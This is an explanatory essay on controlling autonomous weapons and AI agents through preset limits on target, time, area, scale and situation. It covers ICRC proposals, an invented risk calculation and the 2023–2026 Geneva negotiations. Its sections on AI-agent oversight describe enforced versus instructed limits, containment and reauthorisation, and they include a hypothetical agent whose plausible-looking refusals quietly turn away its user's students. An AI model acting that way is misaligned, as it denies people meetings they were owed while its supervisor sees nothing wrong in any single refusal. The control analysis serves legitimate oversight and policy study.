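# Limits on targets, time, area and scale as a way to control autonomous systems

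## Two ways to control a system that acts on its own

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that keeps acting after a person has started it, without waiting for instructions at each step. Examples include landmines, missile-defence batteries, automated cars, share-trading programs and AI agents. The people responsible for such a system can control it in two ways. They can watch it while it acts and step in when it goes wrong, or they can decide beforehand what it may act on, where, for how long, on what scale and in what circumstances. Many operators do some of both.

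An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to uphold the law of armed conflict, has urged states since 2015 to limit such weapons. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the weapon's sensors measure things like heat, shape or movement, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a target profile. A target profile is a general description of what the sensors would detect from a type of target, such as the radar signature, speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not choose the particular object it will hit or know exactly when or where it will strike. The definition does not require artificial intelligence,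 so it includes landmines, but it excludes drones whose pilots pick each target by remote control.

An AI agent is a language-model system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as code, browsers, accounts or payments. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the head of a research group who hands her correspondence to an agent. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Like the user of the weapon, she has set the goal but does not know exactly what the system will do next, in her case which message it will send.

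Supervision means that a person watches a system while it acts and can approve, stop or correct it. The researcher supervises her agent if she reads each draft before it goes out. An operating envelope is the set of targets or actions, times, places, quantities and situations within which a system may act. To let the agent work while she teaches, she could set an envelope on Monday that allows it to answer colleagues and arrange meetings, forbids it to forward unpublished manuscripts, limits it to forty messages a day, and ends its access to the mailbox on Friday.

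### Where supervision weakens

Supervision needs a person who understands what is going on and has time to act on it. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, describes a ship defending itself against many incoming missiles. The weapon has to identify, select and attack targets at machine speed, so an operator with a veto may not have time to use it. The study proposes making up for the supervisor's limits with stricter controls on the weapon and its surroundings.

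Slower systems have a different problem: people are bad at monitoring machines. The more reliable an operator believes a system to be, the less closely he monitors it. Operators who have seen many false alarms trust the system too little and override or ignore good information. Boulanin and colleagues give the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 as an example. A person who has been idle for hours may also fail to understand an emergency quickly enough when the machine hands over control, as happened in the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Training and better displays reduce these problems but do not eliminate them.

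Numbers make it worse. The robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whose work the same study reports, proposed a rule for how many people a group of unmanned vehicles needs:

$N_h = N_v + N_p + 1$

Here $N_h$ is the number of humans, $N_v$ the number of vehicles, $N_p$ the number of payloads on them, and the last person is a safety officer. Ten drones with one payload each would need twenty-one people. The exact formula may be wrong, but if it is roughly right, closely supervising a large swarm takes more people than the swarm was meant to free up.

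Supervision also depends on a communications link, which an enemy can jam. Operators of a weapon in contested territory have to plan for losing the ability to monitor it and shut it off, so Boulanin and colleagues conclude that they need other restrictions already in place, such as a narrow target type and a fail-safe. Landmines have no such link, and humans cannot supervise them.

The communication link to an AI agent usually holds, but it is hard to give the person supervising it something useful to review. If a researcher approves every message, she defeats the purpose of having an agent. If she reviews a weekly summary, she learns of any harm only after it has happened. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that declines meetings for a week, each time for a good reason, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. It turns away mostly the researcher's own students, because students tend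 to write at short notice, but no single refusal looks wrong. Approval can also come too late. If an agent has committed an irreversible act before it asks, then, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) puts it, "the interaction is notification rather than control".

Systems with preset limits still need supervision. According to the ICRC, human operators still supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time. Boulanin and colleagues expect supervision to remain necessary but warn that in most situations it cannot be the only safeguard. Preset limits keep working when the operator is tired, outnumbered or cut off, but they depend on people foreseeing the situations a system will face. The researcher who never thought about short-notice requests would not have written a rule for them, which is why Baum and colleagues want people to inspect what an agent did and then revise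 its limits.

### Five kinds of limit

In May 2021, the ICRC recommended binding rules on autonomous weapons, including supervision and limits on the type of target, duration, geographical scope, scale and situation of use. The same five kinds of limit appear in software under other names. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, describes an "Agent Operating Envelope" that defines which actions are permitted or prohibited, which accounts, data, tools and counterparties the agent can reach, how long its mandate lasts and what resources it may use.

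| Limit | In a weapon | In an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Target or action type | Strikes only radars, missiles or warships | May draft and send email but not make payments |
| Duration | Switches itself off after thirty minutes | Loses its login at the end of the day |
| Area | Stays within a mapped zone, or fixed in one place | Works in one folder or one account |
| Scale | Carries out a set number of engagements | Has a ceiling on money spent or messages sent |
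| Situation of use | Operates only where there are no civilians | Runs only on a test copy of a database |

In weapons, scale mainly means the number of engagements, or how many times the system may select and attack something. The usual proposal for target type is to allow only military objectives by nature. These are objects that are military in themselves, such as a tank or a missile, and not a hotel or a lorry that soldiers are using.

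Some of these limits are easier to apply than others. A clock can measure duration and a counter can measure scale. A limit on target type works only if a sensor can distinguish targets from other objects, and often it can't. In the ICRC's example, a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over has a high risk of striking similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A limit on the situation of use depends on facts outside the system. Someone has to confirm that no civilians are present, then keep them away with fences, warnings or an exclusion zone while the weapon is active.

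The limits also depend on one another. Because people and objects move about, a weapon that operates for a long time needs a narrower target profile and a smaller area to be as predictable as one that operates briefly. Similarly, a rule about action type might permit forwarding manuscripts from the researcher's files to a fellow academic. Each forward might be harmless, but without a limit on scale, half a dozen would spread confidential work more widely than she would accept.

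All of these limits have drawbacks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that tightly restricting an agent's scope makes it easier to control and less able to do harm, but also far less general. The paper considers this approach well suited to fairly simple work, such as claims processing or standard customer enquiries.

### What a limit can do

The simplest use of a limit is to cap the worst case. An agent that can spend only 200 euros a day cannot lose 10,000 in a day, whatever goes wrong inside it. However, a cap limits only the quantity it applies to. Limiting a weapon to a single engagement does not prevent it from hitting a bus. A cap on each system also doesn't cap the total, since five hundred agents with 200 euros each can spend 100,000. *AI-GRACE* therefore requires whoever authorises an envelope to consider concurrent actions and aggregate exposure as well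 as single acts.

Limits can also make effects predictable to the person who starts the system. This matters most for weapons, because international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive, and take precautions. In the ICRC's view, only humans can make those judgements, and with an autonomous weapon they must make them at activation, since no human decision comes later. The commander must therefore be satisfied that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins.

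If a commander activates an anti-tank weapon for half an hour over a stretch of empty desert, she can more or less list what might come into range. If the same weapon runs for three days across a province with roads and villages, she cannot, and she can give little assurance that each strike will be lawful. The ICRC concludes that a commander can assess lawfulness only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings. Boulanin and colleagues ask for "reasonable certainty" about the effects, which is less than perfect prediction but still rules out a good deal. The difficulty of predicting effects seems to be the strongest argument for limits in the military case. It applies even when a weapon works exactly as its makers intended, because the user may not be able to predict what it will strike if it operates for too long or over too wide an area.

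The remaining use of limits is to require *reauthorisation*, a new human decision before a system may continue past a limit. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) formally defines a "delegation envelope" as the set of available actions that pass four tests. Roughly, an action must fit the meaning of the task (semantic), rest on good enough evidence (evidentiary), follow the required procedure (procedural) and fall within the authority the institution has given (institutional). The agent may act freely inside the envelope, must ask at its boundary, and must refer the matter upward or do nothing outside it. Because a program can often only estimate whether an action passes, a second version of the definition requires more confidence for more serious actions, so an agent that is only fairly confident might be allowed to book a room but not to sign a contract.

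Reauthorisation brings back supervision, but the supervisor no longer has to notice a problem in the middle of a long shift, because the system stops at its limit and needs her approval to continue. This works only if the system stops before taking the action that needs approval and she considers whether to allow it. She is hardly making a decision if the limit renews automatically or if she clicks "continue" fifty times a day.

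### What holds the limit in place, and who chose it

The researcher can instruct her agent not to email anyone outside the institute, or she can set the mail server to reject every outside address. The instruction is an *instructed limit*, which the system is told to respect but could exceed. The server setting is an *enforced limit*, which something outside the system's decision-making prevents it from exceeding. Baum and colleagues draw a similar line between alignment, which shapes how an agent responds to reasons, and containment, which restricts what it can do regardless of its disposition. Least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs, falls under containment.

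Enforced limits are safer than instructions, but they work only where a machine can check them. A server can recognise an outside address, but it is much harder for it to recognise that a message to a permitted colleague reveals a confidence, or that students are getting too few meetings. In such cases, an instruction may be the only control available. The ICRC wants any weapon system that its user cannot monitor and switch off in time to have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, and a separate self-deactivation feature in case that mechanism fails.

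Limits also differ in when people choose them. Engineers build some in during design, and these apply to every use. They usually include a weapon's target profile and an automated car's operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds and weather its makers designed it for. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) takes that domain as a model for military agents. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) likewise treats an agent's envelope as a formally specified space in which the agent is certified to operate. Users choose other limits each time they use the system, such as restricting it to a particular valley for the next twenty minutes.

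A limit built in at design is hard for a hurried user to loosen, but the designer sets it without knowing the specific place where the system will be used. Boulanin and colleagues argue that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control measures at the point of use, because the law requires a judgement about the particular attack. Limits chosen for each use can fit the circumstances, but they are only as good as the knowledge and care of the person who sets them.

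### Two tests

Two tests determine whether a limit worked in a given case: *control*, meaning that the effects stayed within what the responsible person intended, and *accountability*, meaning that someone could be made to answer for them.

Both have roots in a philosophical account of meaningful human control by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, which Baum and colleagues adapt to AI agents. The account sets two conditions. "Tracking" requires that a system's behaviour follow the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would have behaved differently if their reasons had been different. "Tracing" requires that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and is in a fit position to bear moral responsibility for it. Baum and colleagues go further and hold that whoever sets an agent's limits must answer for what follows, even without being at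 fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. Their claim concerns what people owe, but the test of accountability also covers whether a court, a regulator or a commanding officer could in fact make them answer.

A system can pass the test of control and fail the test of accountability, or the reverse. Suppose an officer signs an order that activates a weapon over thirty square kilometres for a day, and it strikes a farm vehicle that nobody had in mind. An inquiry can question her because she signed the order, but control has failed. In another unit, a weapon running on the manufacturer's default settings strikes exactly the targets the commander wanted, though nobody there chose those settings or could explain them. Control has held, but it is not clear who would have to answer for the next strike if it went wrong.

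## The Red Cross proposal of 2021

The officer in that example herself chose an area of thirty square kilometres and a duration of a full day. On 12 May 2021, the ICRC argued that such choices need international limits and asked states to adopt them as binding law (ICRC 2021). It had previously left open whether the limits should be law, policy standards or shared practice. In 2021 it proposed two prohibitions, and restrictions on all other autonomous weapons.

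One prohibition covers unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose design or manner of use prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects. A user who does not know what will set a weapon off cannot direct it at a military target, and afterwards nobody can explain why it struck a particular object. The ICRC worries most about machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Some of these programs could keep changing their targeting criteria after activation. Because the prohibition covers use as well as design, it could also apply to a simple weapon that a commander uses where she cannot foresee its effects.

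The other prohibition covers weapons that target people. A soldier who surrenders or collapses from wounds is protected, and a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. Whether someone is protected therefore depends on conduct and intent, which a target profile cannot capture well. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds that such a weapon reduces human life to sensor data and removes the possibility of restraint, since a person may hold fire even when the law would allow a shot. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people except anti-personnel mines. Armed forces already had "sentry guns" that picked out human targets at borders and bases, but a person had to authorise each shot. A software upgrade, or just a change of doctrine, could remove that step.

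All other autonomous weapons, such as missile defences and munitions that search for radars, would stay legal, subject to a combination of the five kinds of limit already described and requirements for human–machine interaction. These requirements would ensure that a person can supervise the weapon effectively, intervene in time and deactivate it.

The ICRC therefore meant the other limits to be combined with supervision, not to replace it. It expected them to make supervision easier, since an operator can follow a small area for a short time better than a large one for days. In *Autonomous weapons* (2021), a statement delivered that August, the ICRC said its recommendations were "not ready-made treaty text". It was addressing a group of states meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty framework that decides by consensus. States were still disputing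 the wording in 2026.

### Where the limits came from

The ICRC drew much of its list from what armed forces already did. ICRC (2016) observed that people seemed able to control existing defences against missiles, rockets and mortars only under operational constraints, such as confining the weapon to a single task. A joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, published in June 2020, turned such observations into a general scheme.

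The two organisations had held a two-day workshop in Stockholm in 2019, where participants worked through fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. They varied the surroundings, the target profile, the sensors, the communication links and the time a weapon could stay in the air. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that no single mix of controls suits every case, but they sorted the useful controls into three groups that closely match the 2021 proposal.

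| Family of control in 2020 | Examples | Counterpart in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon parameters | Target type, operating time and area, size of effects, fail-safes | Limits on target, duration, area and scale |
| Environment | Exclusion zones, barriers, warnings, use away from civilians | Limits on situation of use |
| Human–machine interaction | Supervision, veto, deactivation, training | Supervision, intervention and deactivation |

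When one family of controls is weak, users have to rely more on the others. If civilians may wander into the area, for example, the operator needs to watch more closely. Supervision can also vary within a mission, since a weapon flying towards its search area needs less watching than one that is armed and searching. Boulanin and colleagues doubted that weapon parameters alone would be enough in a changing battle, and expected most uses to need all three families. They allowed a narrow exception for weapons that attack only objects, when the other controls make the user certain enough that no protected person or object is at risk.

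The experts at the workshop disagreed about why the controls were necessary. Some thought that better technology might one day enable a weapon to comply with the law, so that users could relax the controls. Others held that the law requires human judgement regardless of the technology. Both groups accepted the three families of controls as the minimum, so the scheme did not depend on resolving this disagreement.

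### What each limit is for

A commander who activates an autonomous weapon relies on what Boulanin and colleagues call planning assumptions about what is in the area, what the enemy is using, and where the civilians are. She does not know the exact target, time or place of the strike, so her legal judgement holds only if those assumptions are still true when the weapon fires. The limits on time, place and scale are meant to keep that judgement valid for a specific attack.

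A short duration leaves less time for the scene to change, and a small area means the weapon's user has less to know about. She may even be able to keep watch over it with a drone.

Limits on scale tie the weapon's use to the purpose of the attack. The commander has to weigh expected civilian harm against expected military advantage, and the advantage of each strike depends on what has already happened. If three strikes are enough to disable an air-defence site, a fourth may add little advantage while putting the same number of civilians at risk. A cap of three would force her to reassess the attack before continuing.

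The limit on situations of use reduces the risk that civilian objects will trigger the weapon because they resemble its targets, and the risk that civilians will be near a genuine target when the weapon explodes. Both risks are lower where no civilians are present. The ICRC's examples are the high seas far from shipping lanes and fishing areas, and military compounds that can be fenced off. Keeping civilians out of the area is not realistic in a city.

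Supervision lets a commander respond to what the planning missed. The law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A commander who cannot see the area or stop the weapon cannot do this, no matter how carefully she set the limits.

### Military by nature and military by use

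An object is a military objective only if it meets two legal conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank contributes by its nature, while a hotel where troops are staying contributes by its use, and only until they leave.

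The ICRC describes a civilian vehicle that the enemy is using for military action when the weapon is launched but not when it strikes. Suppose a bus is carrying soldiers to the front at nine o'clock, when the commander may lawfully attack it. By ten it is back on its normal route with civilian passengers. The weapon destroys it because its shape, heat and engine noise still match the target profile. The sensor has worked perfectly, and a better one would not have helped, because only the use of the bus changed.

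Objects that are military by nature are safer targets because their status is much more stable. A tank that is a lawful target at nine o'clock is very likely still one at ten. Such objects also tend to look less like civilian ones. In the ICRC's example, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of a type of enemy submarine. Other objects also call for more caution because Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians in war, presumes in case of doubt that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is civilian.

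A rule about target type does not remove the risk of mistaken identity. The ICRC warns that a car or bus might trigger a weapon whose target profile is meant to capture military jeeps or personnel carriers. The weapon would still formally comply with the rule, since personnel carriers are military by nature. To prevent such mistakes, its makers must narrow the profile or its user must keep it to areas without civilian vehicles. The rule also does not protect people inside a lawful target. Missiles and unmanned drones are the easiest cases ethically because nobody is in them.

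### A hypothetical calculation

A simple model shows how the limits work together. All of its numbers are invented. The expected number of wrongful strikes, meaning strikes on civilian objects, is

$E = d \times A \times p$

where $d$ is the number of civilian objects per square kilometre, $A$ is the area the weapon searches in square kilometres, and $p$ is the chance that the weapon mistakes any one of them for a target within the permitted time. If the chance of a mistake in an hour is small, $p$ is roughly that hourly chance multiplied by the number of hours.

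A ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles might cover a circle with a radius of just under two kilometres for half an hour, on open sea with one civilian boat or aircraft per hundred square kilometres. By comparison, a group of ten loitering munitions, which are weapons that circle over an area until they detect a target and then dive into it, might search a hundred square kilometres of farmland for military vehicles for two hours.

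| Case | Civilian objects per km² | Area (km²) | Chance of mistake per object per hour | Hours | Expected wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun | 0.01 | 12 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.000006 |
| Loitering munitions | 5 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Same, shorter duration | 5 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Same, smaller area | 5 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Same, narrower target profile | 5 | 100 | 1 in 20,000 | 2 | 0.05 |
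| Same, emptier surroundings | 0.05 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Same, all four changes | 0.05 | 10 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 | 0.0000125 |

On average, the munitions would hit one civilian vehicle per launch, while the gun would make about six such errors in a million activations. The gun's better target profile accounts for only a factor of ten in that gap, and the emptiness of the sea accounts for a factor of five hundred. These numbers are invented, and others would divide the gap differently, but a weapon's safety record at sea is clearly weak evidence of how safe it would be over farmland.

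Together, the four limits bring the munitions' rate of wrongful strikes close to the gun's, at about one in 80,000 launches, because their effects multiply. No single limit comes close. Relaxing several limits also multiplies the risk. Doubling the radius of the search area quadruples the area, so a commander who doubles both the radius and the duration makes a wrongful strike about eight times as likely.

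A cap on engagements could also require the original group of munitions to stop after two strikes. If mistakes are independent of each other and no real targets use up the strikes, the cap lowers the expected number of wrongful strikes only from 1 to about 0.9, because most launches produce no more than two mistakes. But it prevents three or more wrongful strikes in one launch, which would otherwise have about an 8 per cent chance of happening.

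The cap prevents far more wrongful strikes if the errors are correlated, meaning that one mistake makes others more likely. Suppose the target profile matches a common local lorry. In nine launches out of ten, none of these lorries are nearby, and in the tenth there are many, so all ten munitions hit one. The average is still one wrongful strike per launch, but a cap of two now cuts it to 0.2. Copies of the same software share the same faults, so correlated errors are a realistic danger for groups of weapons. The simple formula gives the right average in this example but doesn't show that all the wrongful strikes happen in one launch out of ten.

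The model also assumes that civilian objects stay where they are. With five vehicles per square kilometre, there are 500 in the search area at any moment. If traffic replaces them every half hour, 2,000 different vehicles pass through in two hours. This turnover doesn't change the expected number of wrongful strikes if the risk to each vehicle is proportional to the time it spends in view. But if the weapon classifies each vehicle once, at first sight, with the same 1 in 500 chance of error, the expected number rises from one to four.

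The formula omits some harms, such as the deaths of civilians beside a lawful target. It also omits the bus that returned to civilian use, unless $p$ includes objects that match the profile correctly but are no longer lawful targets. The value of $p$ is hard to know. A figure from a test range may not hold once an enemy uses decoys, or in surroundings that the designers did not foresee, as with the Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003.

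A low result would not make an attack lawful. Boulanin and colleagues point out that the law requires value judgements, such as whether civilian harm would be excessive, which no one can reduce to a calculation. At most, a commander can use the arithmetic to decide which limit to tighten first.

### What the 2025 legal paper added

In October 2025 the ICRC set out its legal reasoning at greater length in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. In the ICRC's view, each time a weapon selects and strikes a person or object is a separate attack, which starts when a human activates the weapon. A commander therefore cannot excuse one bad strike by pointing to the overall success of the operation. She may consider several strikes together only when they serve a single finite attack, as when loitering weapons hit the radars of one air-defence system.

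The paper also tightened the proposal. The 2021 text gave military objectives by nature as an example of a limit on targets, but the paper would allow no other targets. "Scale" now expressly includes the number of engagements. States should ensure supervision to the maximum extent feasible. Where it is not feasible, they may rely instead on the self-destruction or neutralisation mechanism described earlier, an option the 2021 recommendation did not include. The new wording allows some weapons to operate without a supervisor, and the other limits matter more in those cases.

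The ICRC argues that a self-deactivation feature does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. If a commander could feasibly use another weapon that lets her warn civilians or intervene before the strike, the law may require her to choose it. In that case, she could not excuse a failure to intervene on the grounds that the weapon she used was too fast to stop.

The paper is more specific than its predecessor about the two prohibitions. It argues that weapons whose machine-learning software can change how they select targets during an attack, and some complex swarms, are probably indiscriminate by nature and so already illegal. It also warns that a sensor could confuse a soldier laying down his rifle and raising his hands with one preparing to shoulder it and fire. States disagree even about the white flag, which some treat as surrender and others as a request to negotiate. The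 ICRC adds that large numbers of weapons unable to recognise the wounded or surrendering could leave no survivors, and international law forbids fighting on that basis. The paper does not address the difficulty of holding commanders legally responsible for what their weapons do.

### Objections to the proposal

Some states consider national measures sufficient, and one objection to a treaty is that the limits largely restate existing law. The 2025 paper partly supports this objection. The ICRC bases its recommendations on existing principles and says that a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already lead a state to impose many of the limits. The ICRC replies that states disagree about what existing law requires of autonomous weapons. A treaty would set the same requirements for developers and commanders everywhere, and could also address ethical concerns that existing law leaves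 unresolved.

The objection holds for part of the proposal. States already accept that the law prohibits indiscriminate weapons, so a ban on unpredictable ones would mainly clarify which weapons count. But other parts would create new law. A commander may now attack a hotel that houses enemy troops if the attack meets the usual conditions. The proposed rule would bar her from using an autonomous weapon to do so, even in the rare case where she was certain that the troops would stay and no civilians were inside. Enemy soldiers are also lawful targets today, but the ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would protect them from attack by those weapons.

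Those new restrictions might also deprive armed forces of some military advantages. The ICRC reports that proponents of autonomous weapons value them for speed, for closing off an area without stationing soldiers there, for fighting on when the enemy jams communications, and for operating in large numbers with few people. Nearly every limit reduces one of these advantages. A weapon with a thirty-minute limit cannot close off a mountain pass for a week, and a requirement for supervision is hard to meet when the radio link is lost.

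The ICRC first answers that its limits match what armed forces already do. In 2021 they mostly used autonomous weapons against military objects, for short periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. The later paper adds that prohibitions on anti-personnel mines, blinding lasers and small exploding bullets did not stop armed forces from developing anti-vehicle mines, lasers for use against equipment or heavy explosive shells. The ICRC argues that weapons treaties have always balanced military usefulness against humanitarian and other risks.

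This shows that autonomous weapons can be very useful within the limits, above all for defending ships and vehicles. It does not show that the limits would sacrifice little military value in future. The ICRC expects armed forces to want weapons that search wider areas for longer, attack more kinds of target and operate in towns. The limits would make those weapons less useful to armed forces, so the case for the limits has to rest on the protection they give civilians.

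Some proponents argue that autonomous weapons would protect civilians better because machines could be more precise than human soldiers and follow the law more reliably. The ICRC replies that this comparison is wrong, because a human uses the weapon in either case and the difference is whether she has picked the target. Choosing a general type of target is less precise than choosing a particular object, however accurately the weapon then hits it, and under the proposal armed forces could still use better guidance on weapons that people aim. The reply is convincing for cases like the bus, where someone watching might see the soldiers get off. It is weaker where the human has a poor view or only seconds to decide, because the comparison then depends on how often each kind of attack goes wrong. The ICRC argues from how the weapons function, not from measured error rates.

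## The Geneva talks on writing the limits into rules, 2023 to 2026

Only states can turn the ICRC's proposal into binding rules. Most of the bargaining has been in Geneva, among government experts from the states that have joined the CCW. Those states first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By 2026, 128 states had joined, and any one of them can block a text because they decide by consensus.

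In its 2023 report, the expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The group had now accepted, in some form, four of the five kinds of limit that the ICRC had proposed two years earlier. But the report was not binding, and each state could judge for itself when a limit was necessary.

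Later in 2023 the states gave the group the new task of formulating by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts were to draft the content of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty. They met for thirty days over three years, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the meeting where the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later presented the results. They worked from a draft that he revised as the talks went on.

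### The draft of December 2025

The version of 18 December 2025, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, followed much of the ICRC's list. (The initials stand for the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems.) Paragraph 7 of its third part, Box III, listed five measures through which states should ensure human judgement and control:

- **A. Chain of command.** Commanders keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
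- **B. Scale of the operation.** The people responsible for the weapon can anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements it can undertake autonomously.
- **C. Mission parameters.** The system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example through machine learning while in use.
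- **D. Deactivation.** People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself, or both.
- **E. Perimeter and targets.** The weapon operates only within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

The rule on mission parameters protects the other limits. For example, if a commander confines a weapon to one valley for an hour, but its software can add the next valley when it finds nothing in the first, the commander has decided only where the weapon starts searching.

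The restriction to military objects was looser than the ICRC's wording, "military objectives by nature". The ICRC treated the two as equivalent, but a lorry taken over by soldiers could arguably count as a military object while they are using it. The ICRC also wanted a rule keeping the weapons away from places where civilians are present and a ban on weapons that target people, but the draft included neither. All five measures were worded as things states "should" do, and the text remained provisional until the group had agreed on everything.

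### What had gone by September

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a further draft in June, a draft final report in July and a revision on 3 September. The July draft no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to restore that restriction and to add the ban on weapons that target people. It still considered the July draft a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations and urged states to keep the detail in the remaining measures.

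The group's last session began on 31 August. In den Bosch's proposed new wording for that session kept types of target, duration and geographical scope but omitted the number of engagements. The measures appeared in paragraph 36 of the July draft, paragraph 38 of his proposal and paragraph 37 of the revision, so statements from that week refer to the same measures by different paragraph numbers.

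### A minimum or a menu

Delegates argued mainly about whether states would have to apply the measures at all. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one afternoon's debate, the ICRC's delegate called the measures a minimum that must apply to every autonomous weapon, although the details would vary. She pointed out that they set no maximum area or time, and that armed forces already work within such limits. She argued that states could hardly weaken such general wording without making it meaningless.

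Israel saw the list as practical tools that a state might use in some circumstances, and wanted to introduce it with the words "can include, where appropriate". Its delegate argued that the law of armed conflict requires a lawful result but does not prescribe how commanders reach it, so they might exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating parameters, the mission plan or the decision to activate it. Canada also said the measures depended on context and that states did not have to apply all of them together. Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances.

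Bangladesh's delegate found the chair's wording too permissive and warned that phrases such as "can limit" could make essential safeguards optional. Sri Lanka's delegate feared that armed forces would cite the operational context whenever they wanted less control. Pakistan preferred mandatory wording but would accept in den Bosch's compromise. Norway's delegate praised the compromise for presenting the measures as neither mandatory nor optional.

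Nobody in this debate proposed fixed numbers. The appeal to context is a good argument against them, since a ship's gun and a loitering munition need different limits, but it is a weaker argument against requiring a commander to choose *some* area and duration before she activates a weapon. Israel's focus on results also has a difficulty, because nobody knows the results when she activates the weapon. A commander sets limits partly to judge beforehand whether the strikes will be lawful.

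The ICRC's position also has a weakness. If the rule contains no thresholds, the officer who activated a weapon over thirty square kilometres for a day would have complied with it, because she limited both area and time. A mandatory list would improve accountability somewhat by helping an inquiry establish who chose the limits, but it would do less to improve control, because a commander could comply by setting very wide limits.

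China's delegate found even the general wording too restrictive and suggested keeping only the reference to types of target, arguing that different battles call for different methods. That would remove the limits on time and area, which people can check with a clock or a map, and keep the limit on target types, which depends on a sensor telling a military vehicle from a civilian one.

The United States wanted to reorganise the list around harm to civilians. Its delegate considered three measures always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. Restrictions on scale, duration and area would be examples of such steps, as would changing the time or place of an attack. The chair's text required that people be able to limit the weapon's effects. The American wording was stricter, requiring them to actually limit those effects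 where the law demands it.

The American proposal was more permissive about when a weapon must stop. The delegate objected to requiring deactivation "in a timely manner" because the law of armed conflict sets no time limits in the abstract. Drawing on a CCW protocol on mines, he proposed neutralising or deactivating a weapon, to the extent feasible, once it no longer served the military purpose it was activated for. But a military purpose can last a long time. A weapon guarding a mountain pass might stay active for as long as the pass mattered, even while villagers were using the road.

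### The number of engagements

Norway and Nigeria asked the chair to restore the limit on the number of engagements. Nigeria's delegate called it a concrete safeguard and said removing it would weaken the whole package. Norway's delegate accepted that the word "scale" already covered it, but thought commanders needed more specific guidance. She described a cap after which the weapon would need some kind of reauthorisation, so that its results matched what the commander had intended before activation. The ICRC also wanted the limit restored. Denmark welcomed its deletion without giving a reason.

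The deletion mattered because the remaining limits do not by themselves return control to a human after a few strikes. A weapon might destroy ten vehicles in five minutes, all because of the same mistake, while staying within its permitted area and time.

A cap is harder to use in air defence. If a ship's gun were capped at ten engagements and an enemy fired fourteen missiles, the gun would stop for permission while missiles were still incoming. The December draft listed the number of engagements as something to limit but did not fix the number, so a commander could have avoided this problem by setting a higher cap. The same flexibility would have let a commander set the cap so high that it never took effect.

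The US armed forces already have a rule that combines limits with reauthorisation. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, an autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or seek further input from its operator before continuing. Developers must test weapons against this requirement before the armed forces field them.

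The directive shows that a major military power can write such limits into its own rules, but like the Geneva drafts, it sets no maximum time or area. The limits depend on what the commander intended, so a commander who intends a long search over a wide area gets loose limits. The directive is also internal policy, which the Pentagon can change without any other state's agreement.

### When circumstances change after activation

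The chair's proposal allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with the law. Norway's delegate thought this implied that a judgement before activation was always enough. She said that it sometimes is, but that attackers have a duty of constant care, which can require them to reassess when circumstances change.

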